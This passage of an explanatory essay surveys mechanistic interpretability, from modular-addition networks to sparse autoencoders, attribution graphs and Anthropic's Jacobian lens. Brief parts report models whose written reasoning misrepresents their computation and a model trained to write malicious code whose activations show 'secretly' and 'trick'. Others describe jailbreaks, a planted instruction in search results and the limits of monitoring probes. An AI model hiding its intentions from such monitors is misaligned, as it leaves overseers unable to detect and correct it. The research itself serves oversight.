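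The Center also proved a similar principle for networks of points and lines that contain far more triangles than expected. The proof was fairly uninteresting, because the setting allowed too few kinds of structure. *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* (2025) shows that, with an additional assumption, a weak version of the conjecture implies much stronger ones. This would make a proof of the weak version more valuable, but it does not make the conjecture more likely to be true. Neyman suspects that even if the conjecture is true, it cannot be proved from the usual axioms of mathematics, because they may not be enough to rule out a circuit that has P by chance.

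In 2025 the Center turned to a more concrete goal. *Competing with sampling* describes it as estimating a network's behaviour from its weights at least as well as one could by running the network on random inputs. According to *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, the Center now has a method that estimates the average output of a simple type of network more efficiently than sampling does. But this result holds on average over random weights, and a trained network may contain structure that makes the estimate wrong.

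The Center hopes to correct for this by recording structure as training creates it, partly because someone could disguise the finished weights. It does not yet have a general way to describe such structure or a full understanding of how to use it. In the same post, the Center admits that it does not fully understand "a single non-trivial problem of this type" and that continued failure to find good small examples could be a "huge red flag".

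## Small networks that have been explained in full

Researchers have come closest to a complete explanation with small networks trained on simple arithmetic. The most studied task is modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock. Four hours after ten o'clock is two o'clock, because 14 divided by 12 leaves a remainder of 2.

### A network that learned late

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained a network to add two whole numbers from 0 to 112 and give the remainder after division by 113. The network is a one-layer transformer with about 227,000 weights, a very small version of the type of network behind most language models. It looks up a list of 128 numbers, called an embedding, for each input. An attention layer mixes the two embeddings in proportions that it calculates from the inputs, and 512 hidden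 units process the mixture. The network then scores each of the 113 possible answers and outputs the highest-scoring one.

The network received each number as an arbitrary symbol, so nothing in the input showed that 57 comes after 56. It trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. After about 1,400 passes through these examples it had memorised them, but it still did badly on the other pairs. Its accuracy on those rose to nearly 100% only after about 10,000 passes, a delayed jump that researchers call grokking.

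The jump depended on weight decay, a training rule that shrinks every weight slightly at each step, so weights stay large only if they keep reducing the error. Without weight decay or something similar, the network never learned to add pairs that were not in its training data.

### Adding angles

Nanda and colleagues found that the network places the numbers around a circle and adds their angles. Let p be the number we divide by, and put each number a at the angle wa, where w = 2πk/p. The whole number k, called the frequency, is how many times the numbers from 0 to p − 1 wind around the circle. The procedure has three steps:

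1. Look up cos(wa), sin(wa), cos(wb) and sin(wb).
2. Combine them with the identities cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb) and sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb).
3. Score each possible answer c by cos(w(a + b − c)), which equals cos(w(a + b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))sin(wc).

The score is 1 when a + b − c is zero or a multiple of p. If p is prime, as 113 is, every other answer scores lower. The procedure doesn't need to divide, because a full turn of the circle leads back to the same point.

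Take p = 7, a = 3, b = 5 and k = 1. The number 3 is at 154.3° and 5 is at 257.1°. Their sum is 411.4°, which is one full turn plus 51.4°, the position of the number 1. The network works with coordinates instead of degrees, so it computes the cosine of the sum as (−0.90)(−0.22) − (0.43)(−0.97), or about 0.62, and the sine as about 0.78. The scores are then:

| Answer c | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
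|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 | −0.22 |

With p = 113 and k = 1, the right answer scores 1 and its neighbours score cos(2π/113), or about 0.9985. The margin is only 0.0015, so a small error could make the network choose the wrong answer.

Using a different single frequency does not help. If k = 14, an answer that is wrong by 8 scores 0.9985, because 14 × 8 = 112, which is just short of 113. Every frequency has some wrong answer that scores equally high, but which answer that is differs from one frequency to another. With k = 35, an answer that is wrong by 8 scores −0.99, so adding the two scores rules it out.

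The network that Nanda and colleagues studied most closely used five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If we add the scores from each frequency with equal weight, the right answer gets 5 and no wrong answer gets more than 2.6.

### How the researchers recovered and tested the procedure

None of this is visible in the raw weights. The researchers first noticed that activations throughout the network rose and fell regularly as the inputs increased. They then applied a Fourier transform, which rewrites a list of values as a sum of waves. Of 56 possible frequencies, only six were noticeably present in the embeddings, and the later parts of the network used five of those. Describing the network in terms of waves made it readable without changing it, much as undoing the rescaling did for the two-unit network in the first section.

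The weights from the hidden units to the scores consisted almost entirely of ten patterns, a sine and a cosine for each of the five frequencies. When the researchers measured the hidden units' activations along these patterns, they found the sines and cosines of w(a + b), as in the second step. Added up over the five frequencies, the formula in the third step accounted for 95% of the variation in the final scores.

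When the researchers removed any one of the five frequencies from the scores, the network performed much worse. Removing everything except the five reduced its error by 70%, so the rest had been slightly harmful noise. Replacing 433 of the 512 hidden units with simple formulas in sines and cosines did not change accuracy. Four more networks, trained from different random starting weights, used the same procedure, each with its own set of three or four frequencies.

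Once Nanda and colleagues knew the procedure, they could look for it in earlier versions of the network. They measured how well each version did with only the five frequencies, and how badly it did on the training examples without them. During the first 1,400 passes, the network memorised its examples and did not use the five frequencies. Over the next 8,000 passes it gradually came to rely on them more, but ordinary tests did not detect this because its performance on both training pairs and new pairs hardly changed. Weight decay then removed the memorised answers, and accuracy on new pairs rose suddenly.

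The researchers could not have used these measures to predict the jump, because they had to know which frequencies the finished network would use. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, observes that researchers typically work out such measures afterwards and have demonstrated them most completely for grokking. *Flat Loss, Evolving Features* (2026) avoids part of this problem by measuring the share of the variation in the hidden units that depends only on a + b, which requires knowing the task but not the final frequencies.

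The account has led to some successful predictions, though. According to the review, Varma and colleagues explained grokking as a competition between a memorising circuit and a generalising one that weight decay favours. They predicted that a network that had learned the general method could lose it if trained further on far fewer examples, and experiments confirmed this.

### The clock and the pizza

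Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) reported in *The Clock and the Pizza* that similar networks can learn a different procedure. They called the procedure described above the Clock and the new one the Pizza.

The Pizza also places numbers on a circle, but it then takes the point halfway between a and b. By another standard identity, this midpoint is

cos(w(a − b)/2) × (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2))

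All pairs with the same remainder therefore have midpoints on the same line through the centre, so the line, or slice of the pizza, that contains the midpoint determines the answer. The network's score for c is roughly |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c)).

The extra factor makes the two procedures distinguishable. With p = 7 and k = 1, all of these pairs have the answer 1:

| Pair | Clock's score for the right answer | Pizza's score for the right answer |
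|---|---|---|
| 4 and 4 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 3 and 5 | 1.00 | 0.62 |
| 2 and 6 | 1.00 | 0.22 |

The Pizza algorithm is weakest when the two numbers are on nearly opposite sides of the circle, because their midpoint is then close to the centre. Using several frequencies helps because each has its own circle, and two numbers nearly opposite on one circle may be close together on another.

Zhong and colleagues trained networks to add modulo 59. In one, they fixed the attention layer to mix the inputs equally. When they kept only one of that network's circles, the Pizza formula accounted for 99% of the variation in its scores and the Clock formula for 75%. A network with ordinary attention behaved more like the Clock. The researchers suggest this is because the Clock has to multiply numbers that depend on the two inputs, which attention can do. The Pizza needs only absolute values, and two ordinary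 hidden units can compute one, since |z| = r(z) + r(−z). As the researchers gradually strengthened the attention, networks switched fairly sharply from the Pizza to the Clock.

Many of their networks did neither. Only 34% of the one-layer networks that solved the task passed a strict test for circular embeddings. Some of the others arranged the numbers along lines or three-dimensional curves, which the researchers left for later study. This makes it hard to call modular addition solved, although *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) cites seven studies in support of its claim that circles are a robust regularity.

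Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, dispute that there are two procedures. They studied all the hidden units with the same frequency as a group, rather than one at a time. In both types of network, including the Clock and Pizza networks that Zhong and colleagues had published, the inputs to these units formed the same flat disc, as expected if the network adds the two positions. They conclude that the Clock is possible in theory but "does not occur naturally in practice".

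*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) gives a single description of both. It compares the networks to the Chinese remainder theorem, which lets someone identify a number below 35 from its remainders after division by 5 and by 7. Each frequency narrows the answer to a set of roughly evenly spaced numbers, and only the right answer belongs to all the sets. In the example above, k = 14 could barely distinguish answers that were 8 apart, and another frequency ruled out the wrong ones.

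The dispute is partly about how much detail a description should include. All sides agree that these networks use a few frequencies and add up scores that peak at the right answer, but they disagree about how the hidden units produce those scores. Zhong and colleagues measured a difference in the final scores of their two networks, so the networks may share a representation without being identical. But if Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues are right, a famous example of a full explanation had a mistake in the middle for more than two years, even though it predicted the network's outputs well and passed its intervention tests.

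### The step inside the hidden units

Nanda and colleagues wrote that they had managed to "fully reverse engineer" the algorithm. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) object in *Modular addition without black-boxes* that earlier work had described the hidden units' inputs and outputs, but not how the units turned one into the other. Zhong and colleagues had checked this step for the Pizza algorithm by running every input, which Yip and colleagues do not count as an explanation.

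They studied networks with fixed attention. The hidden units receive waves in half the angle, w(a + b)/2, and have to produce waves in the full angle. Each unit responds to a wave with its own offset φ, and the weights leading out of it form a wave with twice that offset. If there were infinitely many units with evenly spread offsets, adding up their contributions would be the same as calculating this integral, where r again turns negative numbers into zero:

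∫ r(cos(w(a + b)/2 + φ)) × cos(wc + 2φ) dφ = (2/3) cos(w(a + b − c))

The integral runs over a full turn. The right-hand side is the score from the third step of the Clock, multiplied by a constant. A real network has a limited number of units, so it approximates the integral by adding up the areas of rectangles under a curve, one for each unit.

This explains why the offset going out of a unit is double the offset coming in, which had looked like a coincidence in the weights. It also fits the network's behaviour, since the sum of the rectangles differed from the exact integral by only 3% to 5%. But when Yip and colleagues tried to prove from the weights, without running every input, that the error must be small, they could only prove upper bounds of 48% to 70%, depending on the frequency. They could not efficiently show how errors in neighbouring rectangles cancel out.

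They also found that the Clock formula fit the final scores of a supposed Pizza network better than the Pizza formula did, explaining 98% of the variation instead of 86%. The network's hidden units contain a weaker wave at twice their main frequency, which raises the score of the right answer for pairs on opposite sides of the circle. This corrects the Pizza's main weakness and makes the outputs look like the Clock's, so anyone who had examined only the outputs would probably have named the wrong procedure.

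The explanation fit some networks better than others. Yip and colleagues trained 151 networks, and in 100 of them every hidden unit had the same main frequency coming in and going out. In another 27, the two frequencies differed in fewer than ten of the 512 units.

### Turning an explanation into a proof

Researchers need a way to judge whether an explanation of a network is good enough. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) proposed using the explanation to prove how accurate the network is. If the explanation is right, the proof should be much shorter than a check of every input.

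An easier task is finding the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. The networks trained on it had an attention layer and no hidden units of the kind that Yip and colleagues studied. The explanation is that the network gives more attention to larger numbers and copies what it attends to. A number gets about 3.4 times as much attention as a number smaller by 1. Given 40, 39, 12 and 5, for example, the network gives about 77% of its attention to 40 and nearly all the rest to 39, so it answers 40.

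There are 64⁴ inputs, or about 17 million, and one can prove the network's exact accuracy by trying them all. A shorter proof uses the network's structure. If the network is right on certain simpler inputs, containing at most three different numbers, it must also be right on the inputs that combine them, so a computer can skip the combinations. Still shorter proofs also use the fact that attention depends mainly on a number's size. Gross and colleagues tried 102 strategies on 151 networks, with average results like these:

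| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Accuracy it guarantees | Quantities left unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Try every input | 140 trillion | 99.92% | 1 billion |
| Use the network's division into parts | 34 million | 95.3% | 16,000 |
| Use the detailed explanation | 2 million | 70.2% | 8,000 |

The last column estimates how many numbers one would still have to look up to describe the network's behaviour, if the assumptions behind the proof are correct. This measures how complete each explanation is, and none of them is fully complete.

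The guarantees fall because a proof has to cover the worst case for anything the explanation leaves out. All three rows describe the same networks, which are right 99.92% of the time, but the shortest proof cannot rule out that small unexplained effects combine to cause many more mistakes. When Gross and colleagues simplified several sets of weights separately, the worst-case errors multiplied until the guarantee was worthless, although the actual errors were small. They suspect there is often no short, readable reason why such errors don't build up. They suggest that future work might settle for estimates of typical behaviour. The Alignment Research Center, which funded the project, is now trying to produce such estimates.

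*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends compact proofs as a test because they favor explanations that are both accurate and simple. This test is also much harder to pass by luck than a comparison of outputs. Gross and colleagues found that proofs of the same length tended to give better guarantees for networks that followed the explanation more closely. But the test may be too strict for some purposes. An engineer who wants to know why a network confuses 40 with 39 can learn it from the attention ratio, without a proof about all 17 million inputs.

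### How far the example goes

The optimistic interpretation of this work is that researchers examined seemingly meaningless weights and found a procedure nobody had designed. Someone who had never thought of adding remainders by rotation could have learned the method from the network. This counts against the idea that training generally produces something like Wolfram's wall of odd stones, at least when the network has to handle new cases and weight decay penalises wasteful solutions. The finding also extends beyond transformers. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports the same products of sines and cosines in an image generator that received pictures of two numbers and had to draw their sum. Researchers are also beginning to explain why training finds these waves. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026)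 attributes them to a kind of lottery, in which features that start with favourable random weights come to dominate.

Sceptics can answer that the task was unusually easy to analyse. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that modular addition looks like a large table but becomes simple when written in terms of waves, and mathematicians knew this long before anyone trained a network on it. Once Nanda and colleagues noticed the waves, they knew what to look for, unlike Jonas and Kording with their chip. Nobody has similar mathematics for tasks such as recognising sarcasm.

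Nanda and colleagues say that the work also took a lot of manual effort and that researchers would need to automate it for larger models. Their network performed one task and had only 12,769 possible inputs, all of which a laptop could check in moments. A large language model also does arithmetic, but its weights serve many other tasks as well.

Both interpretations are reasonable, because they concern different questions. The modular addition network shows that training can produce a procedure short enough for a person to learn, but modular addition has a short solution to begin with, so the network provides little evidence about tasks that may have none. The network also worked better without the parts that the explanation left out, so researchers could dismiss those parts as noise. They could not do the same with Othello-GPT, where the unexplained parts still helped choose legal moves.

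## What interpretability has shown about large language models

Large language models are much harder to analyse than the networks that add remainders, so researchers have built general tools that divide a model's activity into pieces people can interpret. Researchers test these pieces by changing them and observing how the model's output changes.

### Sparse autoencoders

Single units are a poor basis for explaining a language model, because most of them respond to several unrelated things. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) attributes this partly to superposition, in which a model represents more concepts than it has units and so cannot give each concept its own unit.

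Two units can hold three topics if their activations can be negative:

| Topic of the text | Unit 1 | Unit 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Tax law | 1 | 0 |
| Baseball | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| French cooking | −0.5 | −0.87 |

Unit 1 changes for all three topics, but the two units together identify the topic. Multiplying the activations by the two numbers in each row, adding the products, and setting negative totals to zero gives a score for each topic. For a text about baseball, the scores are 0 for tax law, 1 for baseball and 0 for French cooking.

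A text about tax law for baseball clubs gives activations of 0.5 and 0.87, and the same calculation finds both topics at half strength. A text about all three topics gives 0 and 0, because their activations cancel out. The arrangement works only if few topics occur at once, but any one text covers very few of the topics a model represents.

A sparse autoencoder is an auxiliary network that looks for such a table when nobody knows the topics. It turns a list of activations x into a much longer list of feature values z, most of them zero, and then rebuilds x from z. *Beyond Black Boxes* (2025), which applies the method to a model of brain recordings, describes the standard version in two steps:

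z = r(W(x − b) + c)

x̂ = Vz + b

Here W and V are grids of weights, b and c are lists of constants, and r again turns negative numbers into zero. Each column of V is the pattern of activations for one feature, like a row of the table above. Training usually minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + zₙ)

The first term is the error in rebuilding the activations. The second is a penalty on the feature values, and λ sets its weight. *Beyond Black Boxes* uses a variant that drops the penalty and instead keeps the k largest feature values and sets the rest to zero.

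Without a penalty like this, the autoencoder could describe the activations unit by unit. For the text about baseball, it would need a value of 0.5 for "unit 1 is negative" and 0.87 for "unit 2 is positive", or 1.37 in total. The baseball feature rebuilds the same activations with a single value of 1, so the penalty favours it.

*Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) was an early application of sparse autoencoders to text. In 2024 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, trained an autoencoder with 34 million features on Claude 3 Sonnet. One feature was active for text about the Golden Gate Bridge and for pictures of it. When researchers held the feature far above its normal value, the model described itself as the bridge.

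### Whether the features are useful

A feature with a clear label may still have no practical use. In 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried to use sparse autoencoders to detect harmful intent in users' requests. They tested their detectors on new jailbreaks, which are requests worded to get round a model's refusals. They had expected a probe limited to a few features to ignore accidental patterns in its training examples, and so to cope better with unfamiliar wording.

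Smith and colleagues found that a probe on sparse autoencoder features did worse than an ordinary linear probe on the raw activations, which did surprisingly well. The features helped the team quickly find accidental patterns in its own data, though simpler methods might also have found them. The team concluded that sparse autoencoders were unlikely to be a "magic bullet" and turned to other research. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* reached a similar result for probing in general. Autoencoders sometimes did better on individual datasets, but adding them to a set of simpler methods brought no consistent improvement.

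The researcher Sam Marks objected to this test because even an autoencoder that divided activations perfectly into human concepts might not produce a better detector, since a detector does not have to use human concepts. A DeepMind researcher replied that the size of the gap suggested the autoencoder had missed the relevant concepts, and that the team had also considered several other failures.

Marks prefers a different use of interpretability. Suppose a program guesses people's professions from short biographies and has learned to rely on their gender. A person can read the labels of the features it uses and switch off those that concern gender. Most other methods would need new biographies in which gender and profession were not correlated. But Marks concedes that deleting the gendered words from the biographies also worked well, so the test was easier than it had seemed.

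A more basic doubt concerns the labels themselves. Researchers often have one language model write a label for each feature and then score how well the label predicts when the feature is active. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) reports that such scores do not separate trained networks from networks with random weights. A network with random weights still gives similar activations whenever it reads the word "bridge", so an autoencoder can find a "bridge" feature in it even though the network has learned nothing about bridges.

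A good label is therefore weak evidence about what training has produced. Li and colleagues guarded against this problem by also running their Othello probes on a random network. Interventions are a better check. The Golden Gate feature passes an intervention test, but few people have tested millions of features one by one.

### Tracing a single answer

Lindsey and colleagues tried to trace how a model gets from a question to an answer, which a list of features does not show. They studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024.

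The researchers first trained a replacement model in which 30 million features replace the ordinary hidden units. For each prompt, this model copies the original's attention patterns, which control how information moves between words, and adds a correction wherever its activations differ from the original's. Nobody can interpret the corrections, but they show how much the features leave out. The researchers then calculate how strongly each feature raises or lowers later ones, discard the weak connections, and group features with related meanings by hand. They call the result an attribution graph.

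For example, the model correctly completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The graph contains a path from Dallas to Texas and another from Texas and "capital" to Austin, as well as a more direct path. When the researchers replaced the activity for Texas with activity for California, the model answered "Sacramento", which it would not have done if it had only memorised the sentence.

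The graph for 36 + 59 has two main routes, which run in parallel:

| Route | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Approximate | A number near 36 and a number near 60 | The sum is near 92 |
| Last digit | A number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 | The sum ends in 5 |

The nearest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, and the next nearest, 85, is more than twice as far away. So the model can combine two partial answers, "about 92" and "ends in 5", into the right one without carrying a digit.

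The researchers also asked the model how it had got the answer. Its reply described adding 6 and 9 to make 15, carrying the 1, and adding the tens. When they traced the model's computation in this longer conversation, they found the same features and the same two routes as before. The model had learned to calculate and to describe calculation from different parts of its training, and its description matches the textbook method. A model's written reasoning is therefore not a reliable record of its computation, and Lindsey and colleagues say that it often misrepresents that computation.

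The features for the last digit are also active outside explicit sums. One of them, for adding numbers ending in 6 and 9, was active in a table of astronomical measurements, where it helped to predict that a period of about 39 minutes starting at minute 6 would end at minute 45. It was also active in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where the model had to work out the year of publication, 1995. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for two numbers ending in 9, the predicted year changed to 1998. They do not know how the model recognises that a citation requires addition.

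In a medical example, the prompt described a woman 30 weeks pregnant with high blood pressure, a headache and pain under the ribs. The model suggested asking about her vision. Features for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous pregnancy condition, were active although the prompt did not name it. Suppressing these features made the model suggest asking about her appetite instead, which fits the gallbladder disorders that the model had also represented.

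Another graph was less clear. Given the case of a tired, breathless man with swollen ankles, the model suggested asking about chest pain, which would help distinguish between two heart conditions. A doctor might infer from this answer that the model had compared the two conditions, but the researchers could not tell from the graph whether it had.

These examples are successes that the researchers chose to publish. The researchers estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even the successful graphs captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. They found words planned in advance in only about half of the rhyming poems they examined, perhaps because the model did not always plan or because the tool missed the plans.

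Critics can also object that a graph describes the replacement model rather than Claude. The interventions partly answer this objection, because the researchers made them in the original model and chose their labels before seeing the results. But some effects have to match the graph because the method holds the earlier layers at fixed values. Lindsey and colleagues therefore give most weight to changes in the model's answers, such as the change to "Sacramento".

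### Models trained to be legible

Developers can limit a model's connections during training so that there are fewer to interpret, instead of searching for interpretable parts afterward. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI forced most of a model's weights to stay at zero, so that each unit depends on only a few others.

Researchers gave language models simple tasks and looked for the smallest set of parts that could do each one. One task was to close quoted text in a computer program with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. In a sparse model, one unit detects a quotation mark and another records whether it is single or double. A later attention step uses the first unit to find the opening mark and copies the type recorded by the second to the end of the text, a procedure that a programmer could have designed.

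On average, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted text about equally well. Gao and colleagues found that a circuit could do its task when they removed the rest of the model, and that the model did the task badly when they removed only the circuit. The second test matters because a model may contain several mechanisms for the same task, so removing one that works on its own may make little difference.

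*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in weight-sparse transformers can be explained individually. This fraction is far larger than in ordinary models, where the same weight can take part in many circuits and do something different in each.

Gao and colleagues found that making a model's weights sparser makes the model easier to interpret but less capable. The 2026 study describes sparse models as keeping only "some" ability to model language. Larger models improved this tradeoff, but the team had not managed to keep models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, while commercial models have many billions. This gives some support to Wolfram's expectation that forcing trained systems to be understandable makes them less powerful, though it does not show that the loss must always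 be so large.

Gao and colleagues offer a partial answer to this problem by using a sparse model to study an ordinary, dense one. They trained a sparse model together with linear "bridges" that convert its activations into those of an existing dense model and back. A researcher could then find something in the sparse model, which is easier to read, and test it in the dense model. However, the bridges do not reduce the amount of computation in the dense model that needs explaining, and the sparse model may contain readable versions of only part of it.

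### Representations that a model can put into words

In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. Working mainly with Claude Sonnet 4.5, they looked for activity that represents something the model could say, whether or not it says it.

Their tool, the Jacobian lens, depends on one calculation. Let h be the activations at some layer and h′ the activations at the last layer, at the same word or a later one. Calculus gives the rate at which each number in h′ changes with each number in h. The researchers average these rates over a thousand texts to get a grid J, and read the layer with

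softmax(U × norm(J × h))

Here norm adjusts the overall scale. U, the model's final step, scores every text fragment in the model's vocabulary, and softmax turns the scores into shares that add up to 1. This activity generally disposes the model to produce the fragments with the largest shares. Averaging removes effects specific to one text.

When the model processes the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens shows "spider" in the middle layers, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. The researchers replaced the pattern for "spider" with the pattern for "ant" and left the rest of the activations unchanged. The model's answer changed from 8 to 6.

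Across 50 prompts with a hidden intermediate step like this, swapping the step changed the answer to match in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. In another test, Opus 4.5 had to calculate (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, and the lens showed 21, 42 and 49 at successively deeper layers.

The spider result would mean little if the pattern for "spider" already contained some of the pattern for "8". To test this, the researchers compared the depths at which different swaps worked. Swapping the intermediate step worked earlier than swapping the answer, by a median of about 17% of the model's depth, so the model seems to use "spider" before it has worked out "8".

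They also checked whether these patterns matter more than the rest of a concept's representation. Without using the lens, they obtained a pattern for each intermediate concept by averaging activations over prompts that implied the concept. They then split each pattern into a part made of lens patterns and a remainder. The lens part accounted for only about 10–15% of the variation, but swapping it changed the answer as intended in 61% of trials, compared with 28% for the remainder. When they prevented the remainder from affecting the lens patterns in later layers, the success rate for swapping the remainder fell to 6%.

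The model does much of its processing without using these patterns. The researchers gave it a passage in Spanish and replaced the pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French". When asked which language the passage was in, the model answered French, and when asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish, and the replacement didn't affect its ability to detect a French sentence inserted in the middle.

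Gurnee and colleagues measured a large effect on reports and multi-step reasoning from a small part of the model's activity, never more than 10% of the variation at any layer. They infer that this part works like the "global workspace" in a theory of the human brain, where many specialised processes can access the same information. The lens patterns connect with the weights of later components more broadly than other patterns do, which supports the idea that the information is shared. The researchers do not claim that the model has the brain's architecture, and they take no position on whether it has any experience.

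In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Dehaene and Naccache, two originators of the brain theory, call the finding a landmark but caution that nobody has fully demonstrated the sudden, all-or-nothing entry of information that marks the human workspace. In the same collection, Neel Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, replicates some of the findings on an openly available model.

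The gaps in the lens matter more to the question of understanding than the comparison with brains. The lens can detect only concepts that fit into one fragment of text, so "prompt injection" appears as two separate words. It lists "spider", "legs" and "eight" without showing how the model relates them. Its readings are mostly noise in the first third of the layers, and the researchers could not make sense of some later ones. When they tried the same swaps across 16 questions, such as what a country's capital, language or continent is, only 76 of 192 swaps succeeded. Most failures involved concepts that the lens had barely detected.

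### More than one explanation for the same network

Competing explanations of a network can pass the same tests. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) looked for such explanations in networks small enough for a computer to list the candidates. Their first network had two hidden layers of three units each and learned the same task as the two-unit network at the start, "exactly one of two".

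A slightly larger version of the two-unit network shows how rivals can arise:

y = ½[r(x₁ + x₂) − 2r(x₁ + x₂ − 1)] + ½[r(x₁ − x₂) + r(x₂ − x₁)]

For inputs of 0 or 1, the output is 1 when exactly one input is 1, and 0 otherwise. The first bracket counts the ones and cancels the count when both inputs are 1. The second checks whether only the first input is 1 and whether only the second is. If a researcher removes either bracket, the other still gives 0.5 when exactly one input is 1, and 0 otherwise. If any output above 0.25 counts as a 1, each bracket can do the whole task alone. One researcher could therefore publish the first bracket as the explanation, and another could publish the second.

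Méloux and colleagues ran each possible circuit in their network by itself and found 85 that did the task perfectly. They then interpreted each unit in a circuit as a logical operation by deciding which of its activations counted as 0 and which as 1. On average, a circuit had 535.8 interpretations in which all the steps were consistent with one another.

They also worked in the opposite direction, starting with two logical formulas for the task and searching for units that behaved like each formula's steps under intervention. Both formulas fit perfectly, with a total of 159 different ways to match their steps to units.

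The problem of multiple explanations grew with the size of the network. When the hidden layers grew from two units each to five, the median number of explanations that started from a circuit rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one such explanation. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number, but only up to about four tasks. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 circuits that worked.

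One reply is that the test was too easy to pass. The first network had only four basic inputs, and a circuit qualified if it could perform the task, even if the network could also perform it without that circuit. In the formula above, neither bracket is necessary, so the two-sided check that Gao and colleagues used would reject both and keep the four units together. Méloux and colleagues agree that stricter tests may help, such as requiring an explanation to account for everything it leaves out. They doubt that choosing the simplest explanation is enough, because a rival explanation may differ by just one unit.

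A pragmatic reply is that several explanations are harmless if all of them predict and control the network. Physicists, for example, use two formulations of classical mechanics that describe different underlying quantities but make the same predictions. But explanations of a network can agree on every tested input and disagree on others. For example, when both inputs are 0.5, the first bracket contributes 0.5 to the output and the second contributes nothing. Someone who wants to know how the network behaves on untested inputs therefore has to know which parts it actually uses.

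Nobody can list every explanation of a large model, and even finding the smallest circuit is intractable in general, so the experiment cannot be repeated there directly. The same difficulty arises in practice, both in the dispute over whether networks add remainders by the Clock or the Pizza algorithm and with sparse autoencoders. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* cites a 2025 paper that, according to its title, found that autoencoders trained on the same data learn different features. Researchers therefore need more than one successful test before they claim to have found the correct explanation of a large model, though these results do not show that none exists.

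### How researchers' aims changed

In April 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published *The Urgency of Interpretability*, which set the company the goal of being able to reliably detect most problems in its models by 2027. The next month Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott published a commentary, *The misguided quest for mechanistic AI interpretability*, in which they doubted that anyone could compress a large language model into an explanation that a person could understand.

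The two positions are less opposed than their titles suggest. People can detect a problem without a complete account of a model, as the linear probe for harmful requests shows. They can also find out that a model used "Texas" as an intermediate step in reaching "Austin". Hendrycks and Hiscott's doubt counts most strongly against the goal of listing everything a model represents and checking that nothing dangerous is there.

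Some researchers had hoped that sparse autoencoders would lead to such a list. Smith and colleagues wrote that current autoencoders were far from finding a model's true concepts, and that it was unclear whether true concepts existed. *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing* still calls it reasonable to work on more ambitious versions, but distinguishes this from believing that existing ones work well.

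In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) described how his team had stopped trying to reverse-engineer models completely. It now chooses problems where it can measure success on present-day models. He cited Anthropic's work on whether a Claude model recognises that it is being tested, where adding a pattern to the activations had worked better than more complicated methods. Nanda had earlier led the work on modular addition, in which complete reverse-engineering had succeeded on a small network.

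Marks had reached a similar view for different reasons. He thinks that if interpretability will ever be useful, vague and approximate interpretability should already be useful. He estimates that only about 35% of its expected value comes from finding problems nobody anticipated. More comes from distinguishing two kinds of thinking that produce the same behaviour. For example, a model might answer questions with what it represents as true, or with what it represents people as believing. If people are right about every question in the test, its answers will be the same either way.

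Developers might be able to solve that problem by writing harder questions, as one reply to Marks pointed out. The disagreement is then about how much work that would take, which will vary by problem.

### What researchers can establish about a large model

Researchers can reliably learn some limited things about large language models. If they have examples of a concept, they can usually test whether a probe can read it from a model's activations. They can also change a pattern of activity and measure the effect on particular answers. Smith and colleagues expect that developers could already use linear probes to watch for unsafe behaviour with little computation.

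Researchers can only sometimes recover the steps behind a particular answer, or detect an assessment that the model does not express. When Gurnee and colleagues gave a model suspicious search results, the lens readings included words connected with a planted instruction. In a model that other training had made prone to writing malicious code, the lens showed "secretly" and "trick". These clues were useful, and interventions can help show whether such a clue matters. But a reading without alarming words is weak evidence of safety, because the model may represent its intention in a form that the lens cannot read.

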